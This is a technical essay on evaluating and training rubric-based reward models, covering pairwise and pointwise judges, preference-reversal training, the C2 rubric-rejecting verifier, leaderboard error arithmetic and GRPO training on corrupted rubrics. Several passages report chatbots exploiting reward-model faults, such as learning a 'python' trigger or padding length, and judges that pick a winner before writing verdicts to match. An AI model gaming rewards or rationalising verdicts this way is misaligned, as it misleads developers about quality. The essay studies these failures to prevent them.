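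Criterion labels can be wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes having several frontier models score each response on each criterion and keeping the median score. Taking the median removes one model's occasional mistakes but not mistakes that most of the models share.

Models that write a verdict for each criterion can also go wrong by choosing a winner first and then writing verdicts to match. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes a separate model, the probe, that compares the responses on one criterion without access to the rest of the rubric or the final choice. The reward model gets part of its training reward for agreeing with the probe on each criterion. But the probe was trained on another model's verdicts, so it may pass on that model's errors.

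### Reading the responses together or separately

The pointwise version averaged 71.1% on the topic split, 24.5 points below CRM-4B and 4.6 points below the same model with prompting alone. Jia and colleagues trained it with the Bradley-Terry ranking loss and the pairwise version with a classification loss. They think the pairwise version succeeded because it reads both responses at once and can compare them word by word. They also argue that preferences such as "detailed responses with in-depth analysis" have no absolute standard.

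The loss function itself can't explain the gap, because the two losses have the same form. If s is the log-odds that response A wins, both equal

−log σ(s) when the label is A, and −log σ(−s) when the label is B.

Only the way of obtaining s differs: the pointwise model subtracts one score from the other, and the pairwise model produces s directly.

The lack of an absolute standard is not a full explanation either. To rank responses by concision, a pointwise model only has to give longer responses lower scores, which it can do without seeing the other response. Reading both responses should help more when the difference is subtle or when several criteria conflict, yet the pointwise version was already 18.6 points behind on D+, where the lists are unaltered.

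Other pointwise models have done much better. Pitis and colleagues trained one that reached 98.5% on RPR, their reversal dataset, although those pairs are easier. The pointwise Bradley-Terry model in *Omni-Reward* scored 73.7% on non-tied items, compared with 69.7% for a pairwise model that writes out its reasoning. The comparison is uneven because the pointwise model had a different base model and about 30 times as much training data.

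In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained models to give a yes-or-no answer on whether a single response satisfies a stated principle. These models outperformed Bradley-Terry models trained on the same prompts and responses. But the Bradley-Terry models received no principle, so the advantage could come from the principles or from the yes-or-no training. Yu and colleagues found that training on whole lists of responses contributed to their model's performance, which supports evaluating responses together.

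Jia and colleagues report a single learning rate and stopping rule for all their models. These settings may have suited the pairwise version better, widening the gap between it and the pointwise version. That would help explain why the pointwise version did worse than prompting alone.

The other possible cause is that GPT-4o wrote the criteria after reading both responses. *Open Rubric System* (2026) warns that criteria derived from chosen and rejected responses can contain clues to which one was chosen. Criteria written to contrast two responses may be easiest to match to the right response when both are visible. Repeating the comparison with criteria written from the prompt alone would show how much this matters.

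On this evidence, the pairwise version is the better choice for a leaderboard that compares two responses at a time. Developers still train pointwise models because reinforcement learning usually needs a score for each response. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the development of a conversational model, reports using pointwise scores for reinforcement learning and both kinds of model for evaluation. Evaluating with both makes it harder for a chatbot to look better just by exploiting the faults of the reward model that trained it.

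### Training on preference reversals

Pitis and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral RM, a seven-billion-parameter reward model, on 33,667 examples. Of these, 10,167 came from the RPR criteria and another 10,167 from the RPR scenarios. They randomly chose one example from each reversed pair, so the generally better response was no more likely to be preferred than the other.

The remaining 13,333 examples were ordinary preferences from UltraFeedback with uninformative criteria such as "Overall quality" or "N/A". They teach the model to judge general quality when the criterion gives no guidance. When no criterion was given, the model's agreement with Chatbot Arena users fell only from 77.6% to 77.2%, so learning to follow criteria did not noticeably weaken its general judgment.

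The table shows the results before and after fine-tuning. For the negative criterion, the ideal is again for the fine-tuned model to reverse every verdict it gives without a criterion.

| Test | Before | After | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPR criteria | 86.7% | 98.5% | 100% |
| RPR scenarios | 74.9% | 96.2% | 100% |
| Multifaceted Bench | 67.9% | 78.7% | 100% |
| Nonsense criterion, Chatbot Arena | 66.7% | 53.5% | 50% |
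| Nonsense criterion, Preference Bench | 80.8% | 54.2% | 50% |
| Negative criterion, Chatbot Arena | 64.8% | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Negative criterion, Preference Bench | 50.5% | 29.3% | 8.7% |

The RPR gains are partly due to the test pairs resembling the training pairs, since GPT-4 Turbo generated both in the same way. The 10.8-point gain on Multifaceted Bench is stronger evidence because its pairs, which use chatbot instructions as criteria, were not in the training data.

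Fine-tuning nearly fixed how the model handles nonsense criteria but only partly fixed how it handles the negative criterion. On Chatbot Arena, agreement fell from 77.2% without a criterion to 51.8% with the negative one, a little under half the drop that a full reversal would produce. On Preference Bench, the drop was about three quarters of a full reversal. The model had mostly stopped following its default preference on Chatbot Arena, but it had not learned to prefer the worse response. RPR criteria describe qualities that a user might want, so the training data contained little that would teach this. A developer who expects criteria like "no bullet points" should include negative criteria in the training data.

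The structure of the training pairs seems to matter more than their number. Pitis and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on 40,000 examples from the Preference Collection, the training counterpart of Preference Bench, where the winner is usually obvious without the criterion. Accuracy on Multifaceted Bench fell from 67.9% to 64.1%. Fine-tuning on the smaller set with reversals instead raised it to 78.7%. Reversals also raised the accuracy of a much smaller model, Gemma 2B, on the RPR scenarios from 65.5% to 90.9%.

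### Teaching the model to reject a rubric

Criterion labels and reversals both train a model to follow its criteria, which is a disadvantage when the criteria are bad. Kawabata and Sugawara designed C2 to recognise bad rubrics, using only ordinary preference pairs for supervision.

They start by finding out which rubrics help an untrained base model. For each pair, the base model gives a probability to the preferred response and to the other one, first without a rubric. The margin is

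m₀ = log p(preferred response) − log p(other response),

which is the log-odds of the correct verdict. The base model then writes 16 rubrics, and the researchers calculate a new margin m(r) under each rubric r. A rubric is helpful if m(r) > max(0, m₀) and misleading if m(r) < min(0, m₀).

Suppose people preferred the basil guide and the base model gives it a probability of 0.60 without a rubric, so m₀ = 0.41. These invented probabilities show how the rule works:

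| Rubric | Probability of the guide | m(r) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "gives steps" | 0.80 | 1.39 | helpful |
| "suits a beginner" | 0.55 | 0.20 | neither |
| "is concise" | 0.30 | −0.85 | misleading |

"Suits a beginner" weakens the correct verdict without reversing it, so it gets neither label. If the base model had started at 0.40, a rubric that raised the probability to 0.45 would also get neither label, because the verdict would still be wrong.

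Kawabata and Sugawara keep the most helpful and the most misleading rubric for each pair. If either kind is missing, they sample again up to five times before discarding the pair. This left 4,903 of 5,000 pairs for Tulu3-8B and 4,648 for Qwen3-8B.

These rubrics are used to train two models. The generator, which writes rubrics, is trained with direct preference optimisation, which makes it more likely to produce the helpful rubric and less likely to produce the misleading one. In the researchers' blind check of Qwen3-8B's rubrics, training raised the share without errors from 35.0% to 52.5% and lowered the share that were too abstract from 33.8% to 5.0%. The share with requirements beyond those in the prompt rose from 12.5% to 18.8%, possibly because training had led the generator to draw sharper distinctions.

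The verifier, which judges the responses, learns by reinforcement learning. It labels the rubric as helpful or misleading and then picks a response. Its reward is

R = 0.6 × verdict + 0.3 × rubric label + 0.1 × format,

where each term is +1 if correct and −1 if not. A correct verdict with the wrong rubric label earns 0.4, while a wrong verdict with the correct label earns −0.2. The verifier also practises on pairs without rubrics, because in use it has to judge the pair again that way whenever it rejects a rubric.

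C2 averaged 78.5% on four benchmarks with Qwen3-8B, compared with 74.7% for a verifier trained on the same preferences without rubrics. With Tulu3-8B the figures were 58.3% and 55.0%. To see which parts mattered, Kawabata and Sugawara removed them one at a time and averaged the results over three of the benchmarks:

| Version | Tulu3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Full C2 | 64.5% | 83.5% |
| Untrained generator | 63.3% | 82.0% |
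| Verifier that cannot reject rubrics | 62.7% | 81.2% |
| No misleading rubrics in training | 60.9% | 80.7% |

Removing the misleading rubrics lowered scores most, by 3.6 points for Tulu3 and 2.8 for Qwen3. A model apparently needs examples of bad rubrics to learn when to ignore one. But this version's generator was also trained by a different method, and its verifier was trained on about a third fewer examples. Either change could account for some of the loss.

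C2 uses about 2.5 times as many tokens as the ordinary verifier, or 2.3 to 2.4 times by the paper's detailed count. On one GPU, the average time per verdict with Qwen3 rose from 2.0 to 4.8 seconds. The extra computation does not explain the gain, because when Kawabata and Sugawara gave the ordinary verifier 2.5 times as many attempts and took a majority vote, C2 still led by about two points with Qwen3 and two to three with Tulu3.

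Weaker models may not benefit, because they sometimes reject good rubrics, as the mixture test suggested for Tulu3. In one case, a user in Scotland asked whether it would be cheaper to heat one room with electricity or the whole house with gas. The rubric asked for a detailed comparison of costs and efficiencies. Tulu3's verifier rejected the rubric for not mentioning efficiency, although it did, and chose a one-sentence answer with no figures or comparison.

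### Overriding an unusual preference

A verifier that learns C2's labels perfectly may still reject rubrics it should accept, because C2 labels "is concise" as misleading for the basil pair even when the user wants a short answer.

This makes C2's training conflict directly with training on criterion labels. On the D− items that Jia and colleagues used, the correct verdict favors the response the user rejected. If the users' original choices supplied C2's labels, a verifier that learned its task perfectly would score 100% on D+ and 0% on D−, where CRM-4B scores 97.5%.

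Filtering criteria before use can have the same effect. *PReMISE* (2026) describes dropping a criterion unless the preferred response scores higher on it in a large enough share of pairs. Its example of a weak signal is brevity, on which the two responses often score differently, but which favours the preferred one only about half the time. Dropping brevity is sensible for predicting an average preference, but on a personalised leaderboard it would remove one of the preferences on which users differ most.

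C2 was built for model-written rubrics, which often contain mistakes and include criteria no user asked for. In its prompt, the user's instructions take priority over the rubric. A developer could therefore put the user's stated preferences in the request and let the verifier reject only the criteria that a model added. Kawabata and Sugawara did not test this, and the verifier's training on majority preferences might still influence its verdicts.

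Another option is to reject criteria without considering which response won. *RAR²* (2026) proposes keeping a rubric's signal only if it separates the responses and the judgments behind it are stable. For the basil pair, "Is concise" would pass if judges consistently found the two-sentence response shorter, regardless of which response most people preferred. "Cites case law" would fail because it does not separate the two responses.

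Rejections of a criterion should at least be visible. Pan and colleagues warn that a judge can agree closely with people while making unrecorded trade-offs between criteria. C2's explicit label makes a rejection easy to log, and a system could tell the user about it and let them insist on the criterion.

The logged labels can also show whether the verifier is biased against unusual preferences. The D+ and D− lists come from the same writer and describe the same response pairs, so a verifier that rejects criteria only for being badly written should reject both about equally often. If it rejects far more of the D− lists, it is probably rejecting criteria for departing from the majority's preferences.

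## Judging whether the reward model is good enough for its use

How many wrong verdicts a developer can accept depends on what the verdicts are for. A leaderboard averages hundreds of them, so scattered errors have a limited effect. Errors matter more in training, because a chatbot can learn to produce whatever the reward model wrongly rewards.

### Ranking chatbots by one preference

Jia and colleagues built the User-centric Subjective Leaderboard to rank 12 chatbots by how often their responses beat those of Gemini 2.0 Flash. CRM-4B applies a visitor's stated preference to all 522 questions, six on each topic. A conventional reward model, which receives no criterion, supplies the default ranking. These are the ranks of five of the chatbots:

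| Chatbot | Default | Detailed | Concise | Step-by-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 7 | 11 | 4 | 10 |
| QwQ-32B | 10 | 2 | 10 | 7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 12 | 12 | 1 | 11 |

The "detailed" and "concise" rankings have a Kendall correlation of −0.83, where 1 means the same order and −1 the exact reverse. Of the 66 pairs of chatbots, 59 reverse their order, five keep it and two are tied under "detailed".

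This correlation shows that the criterion has a large effect, since a model that ignored the criterion would produce the same ranking both times. Jia and colleagues cite it as evidence that the leaderboard is reliable, but it doesn't show that the individual verdicts are right. A model that always picked the longer response under "detailed" and the shorter one under "concise" would get a correlation of −1, even if many of the longer responses were padded and contained no analysis.

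Averaging can also hide errors. Suppose a chatbot deserves to win a share w of its comparisons and the reward model gets each verdict wrong with probability e. The measured win rate is then

w(1 − e) + (1 − w)e = e + (1 − 2e)w.

If one verdict in five is wrong, true win rates of 70% and 60% are measured as 62% and 56%. The order stays the same, but the gap shrinks from 10 points to 6. With 522 questions, a win rate near 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about 4.3 points either way, so smaller gaps are harder to detect. Detecting them is even harder when visitors restrict the ranking to a few topics, because each topic has only six questions.

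### How mismatches dilute the ranking

Errors do more harm when they favour particular chatbots, as they can when the criterion doesn't fit and the reward model falls back on its default preference. Let m be the share of pairs that the criterion does not fit, w_c a chatbot's win rate on the pairs that it does fit, and w_0 its win rate on the others under the default preference. The chatbot's overall win rate is the weighted average

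W = (1 − m)w_c + m·w_0.

Suppose the criterion "is concise" does not fit 30% of the pairs (m = 30%), and a long-winded chatbot wins 20% of the pairs it does fit and 80% of the rest. The chatbot's overall win rate is 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 80% = 38%, almost twice its rate on the pairs that fit. If the leaderboard counts each misfit as a tie worth half a win, the overall rate is 29%.

The default preference can even reverse a ranking. These invented figures compare a brief chatbot with a long-winded one under "is concise", again with m at 30%:

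| | Brief | Long-winded |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate where the criterion fits | 60% | 45% |
| Win rate under the default preference | 30% | 70% |
| Overall, with the default deciding misfits | 51% | 52.5% |
| Overall, with misfits as ties | 57% | 46.5% |

The brief chatbot leads by 15 points on the criterion and trails by 40 on the default, so it loses first place once the share of misfits, m, exceeds 15 / (15 + 40), or 27%. If misfits count as ties instead, its lead shrinks but doesn't reverse, provided m is the same for both chatbots.

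The value of m will differ between chatbots because it depends on the responses as well as the question. For example, the criterion "gives steps" separates fewer pairs if a chatbot uses steps as often as Gemini 2.0 Flash does. A leaderboard should therefore report m for each chatbot and criterion, along with its rule for misfits. Jia and colleagues give no figure for m.

Some of the published results are hard to interpret without w_0. For example, the published ranks give a correlation of 0.58 between the step-by-step ranking and the default one. This could be because chatbots that people generally like really do give more steps, or because CRM-4B falls back on general quality when a request has no use for steps. Running CRM-4B on the misfits without a criterion would give w_0 and help separate these explanations. The default ranking can't be used to get w_0 because it comes from a different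 reward model.

### Training on faulty rubrics

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automated rewards, reports that negated rubrics cut a chatbot's score from 23.4 to 2.9, while incomplete rubrics did limited damage. The experiment comes from *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025). The conference paper gives a score of 4.3 or 8.2 for negated rubrics, depending on the training method, and 23.4 is the score before any training.

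Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 500 others. A grader model checked each response against every criterion, and the reward was the points earned divided by the positive points available. The researchers then repeated both ordinary rubric training and their own method, RuscaRL, with damaged rubrics. RuscaRL shows the chatbot some of the criteria early in training and then withdraws them.

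| Rubrics used in training | Ordinary training | RuscaRL |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 52.0 | 56.4 |
| Contradictory criteria added | 46.8 | 49.3 |
| Criteria made ambiguous | 43.7 | 49.8 |
| Half the criteria removed | 43.2 | 48.1 |
| Points negated | 4.3 | 8.2 |

With half the criteria missing, ordinary training still produced 69% of the gain it produced with intact rubrics. RuscaRL scored higher than ordinary training under every kind of damage, but it also scored higher with intact rubrics, and contradictory criteria lowered its score more (by 7.1 points, compared with 5.2).

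Negating the points left the wording of the criteria alone and changed the sign of their scores. This is worse than giving the chatbot no useful signal, as the training algorithm shows. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several responses to a prompt and gives response i, with reward r_i, the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

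Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Reversing the sign of every reward reverses every advantage, so the chatbot learns to avoid what the rubric was meant to encourage. This result shows that opposed criteria are a risk, but it doesn't measure how a reward model handles the word "not".

The damage was also easy to miss for a developer who checked only MedQA, a multiple-choice medical test. The chatbot scored 61.8 on it before training and 61.2 after ordinary training with negated rubrics.

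### When a small difference becomes a full-sized reward

GRPO can also turn an irrelevant criterion into a strong training signal. Suppose four responses score 0, 1, 0 and 1 under "gives steps". Their advantages are −1, 1, −1 and 1. If they score −3.00, −2.99, −3.00 and −2.99 under "cites case law", their advantages are the same, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which magnifies small differences. If the longer responses get the slightly higher scores, training will reward length. A yes-or-no grader avoids this when it gives all four responses the same verdict, because every advantage is then zero.

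Such groups could be common. Yazdani and colleagues found that 52.3% to 80.5% of criteria, depending on the dataset and the chatbot, received the same verdict for every response in a group. A long rubric gives some protection. If each criterion independently has an 80% chance of failing to separate the responses in a group, all ten criteria in a rubric would fail about 11% of the time, compared with 80% for a single stated preference.

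The lasting harm from a wrong reward seems to depend on whether the chatbot can learn to trigger it. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that flipped the rewards for 40% of mathematics questions. The chatbot still reached 72.0% on the test, compared with 75.9% without the flips. In another experiment, a checker wrongly accepted responses that used the trigger "python", and the share of correct answers fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker. A reward model that scores longer responses higher whenever the criterion doesn't fit is probably closer to the "python" case, because a chatbot can easily write longer responses.

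### Errors on a few criteria and errors on all of them

Yazdani and colleagues compared concentrated errors with evenly spread ones. They corrupted the judge's verdicts and left the criteria unchanged, so their tests show how errors affect the reward but not which criteria cause them. They measured how closely the resulting advantages matched those calculated from the share of criteria met under clean verdicts, but didn't train chatbots on the corrupted verdicts in these tests.

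They compared two ways of turning verdicts into a reward. The first uses the share of criteria that a response meets. The second, their own method, treats criteria like exam questions and estimates how difficult each one is and how well it separates good responses from poor ones.

At a corruption level of 0.20, their method was 1.3 to 5.1 points closer to the clean advantages than the simple share was when errors affected only some of the criteria. The simple share was 0.8 to 1.2 points closer when errors affected all criteria evenly, or when the judge was too lenient towards responses of certain lengths. This is probably because an unreliable criterion stands out when the others are sound, so the method can give it less influence. Errors tied to length affect many criteria together and can look like real differences in quality.

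An overall error rate isn't enough to choose a method or approve a reward model. Two reward models that each get 10% of verdicts wrong may need different remedies if one makes all its mistakes on the criterion "suits a beginner" and the other makes mistakes on every criterion.

### Better verdicts and better chatbots

More accurate verdicts from a reward model usually improve training, but by unpredictable amounts. Zhou and colleagues compared graders on 940 criteria labelled by experts and then trained a chatbot with each grader. Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-120B agreed with the experts equally well (kappa of 0.74), yet the chatbots trained with them scored 48.9 and 56.6 respectively on HealthBench.

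Kawabata and Sugawara also tested whether C2, which can reject a rubric it classifies as misleading, produces better chatbots than an ordinary reasoning reward model. They used each reward model to train chatbots by direct preference optimisation. The table shows the trained chatbots' win rates against reference chatbots, with the AlpacaEval rates adjusted for response length.

| Chatbot | Reward model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
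|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3-8B | none (before training) | 12.8% | 13.3% |
| | ordinary | 19.0% | 21.3% |
| | C2 | 25.0% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | none (before training) | 37.4% | 70.1% |
| | ordinary | 38.2% | 71.8% |
| | C2 | 40.9% | 74.6% |

C2's accuracy advantage over the ordinary reward model was similar for both base models, but its advantage on AlpacaEval was 6.0 points for Tulu3 and 2.7 for Qwen3. These tests measure general quality, so they are good evidence for using C2 to train a general chatbot, but they don't show that the chatbot would serve a user whose preferences differ from the majority's.

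### An acceptance procedure

1. **Estimate m on a sample from the intended use.** The sample should contain the real questions, criteria and chatbots. For training, the responses should come from the chatbot that the developer will train. Two people label each pair as fitting the criterion or as a particular kind of mismatch, and settle their disagreements. With 300 pairs and an m of 30%, the 95% interval is about 5 points either way.

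2. **Test the mismatches found there.** Most of the test should go to the kinds that are common in the sample, scored with the measures for accuracy, flips and ties described earlier. Rare but harmful kinds, such as opposed criteria, need extra examples. If the model makes no errors on n independent cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, so showing that it is below 5% takes 60 cases without an error.

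3. **Set a limit for each kind before seeing the results.** For a leaderboard, the limits can come from the smallest gap that matters. Suppose two chatbots 10 points apart must stay in the right order, so that errors may shift each win rate by less than 5 points. Naming the wrong winner shifts the count by one win, and naming a winner where the label is a tie or a deferral shifts it by half a win. These invented limits meet the target even if every error favours the same chatbot:

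| Kind of pair | Share of pairs | Error limit | Largest shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion fits | 70% | 4% | 2.8 points |
| Irrelevant, or satisfied by both | 20% | 10% | 1.0 point |
| Conflicting criteria | 10% | 20% | 1.0 point |
| Total | 100% | | 4.8 points |

4. **For training, add limits on errors that the chatbot could exploit.** On pairs where the label is a tie, the reward model should not consistently prefer the longer or more heavily formatted response. On pairs with opposed criteria, it should rarely reward the wrong side. The developer should then run a short trial and repeat the test on the chatbot's new responses, because a reward model that was accurate at the start may be less accurate on what the chatbot has learned to write. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring errors at both the start and the end of training, and tracking a trusted reward alongside the one used for training.

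5. **Restrict the use if one kind fails.** If the model fails only on irrelevant criteria, a leaderboard can count those pairs as ties, and a training run can leave out those prompts. A system that does this needs a reliable way to detect the mismatch, and the developer should test that detector on the same sample.
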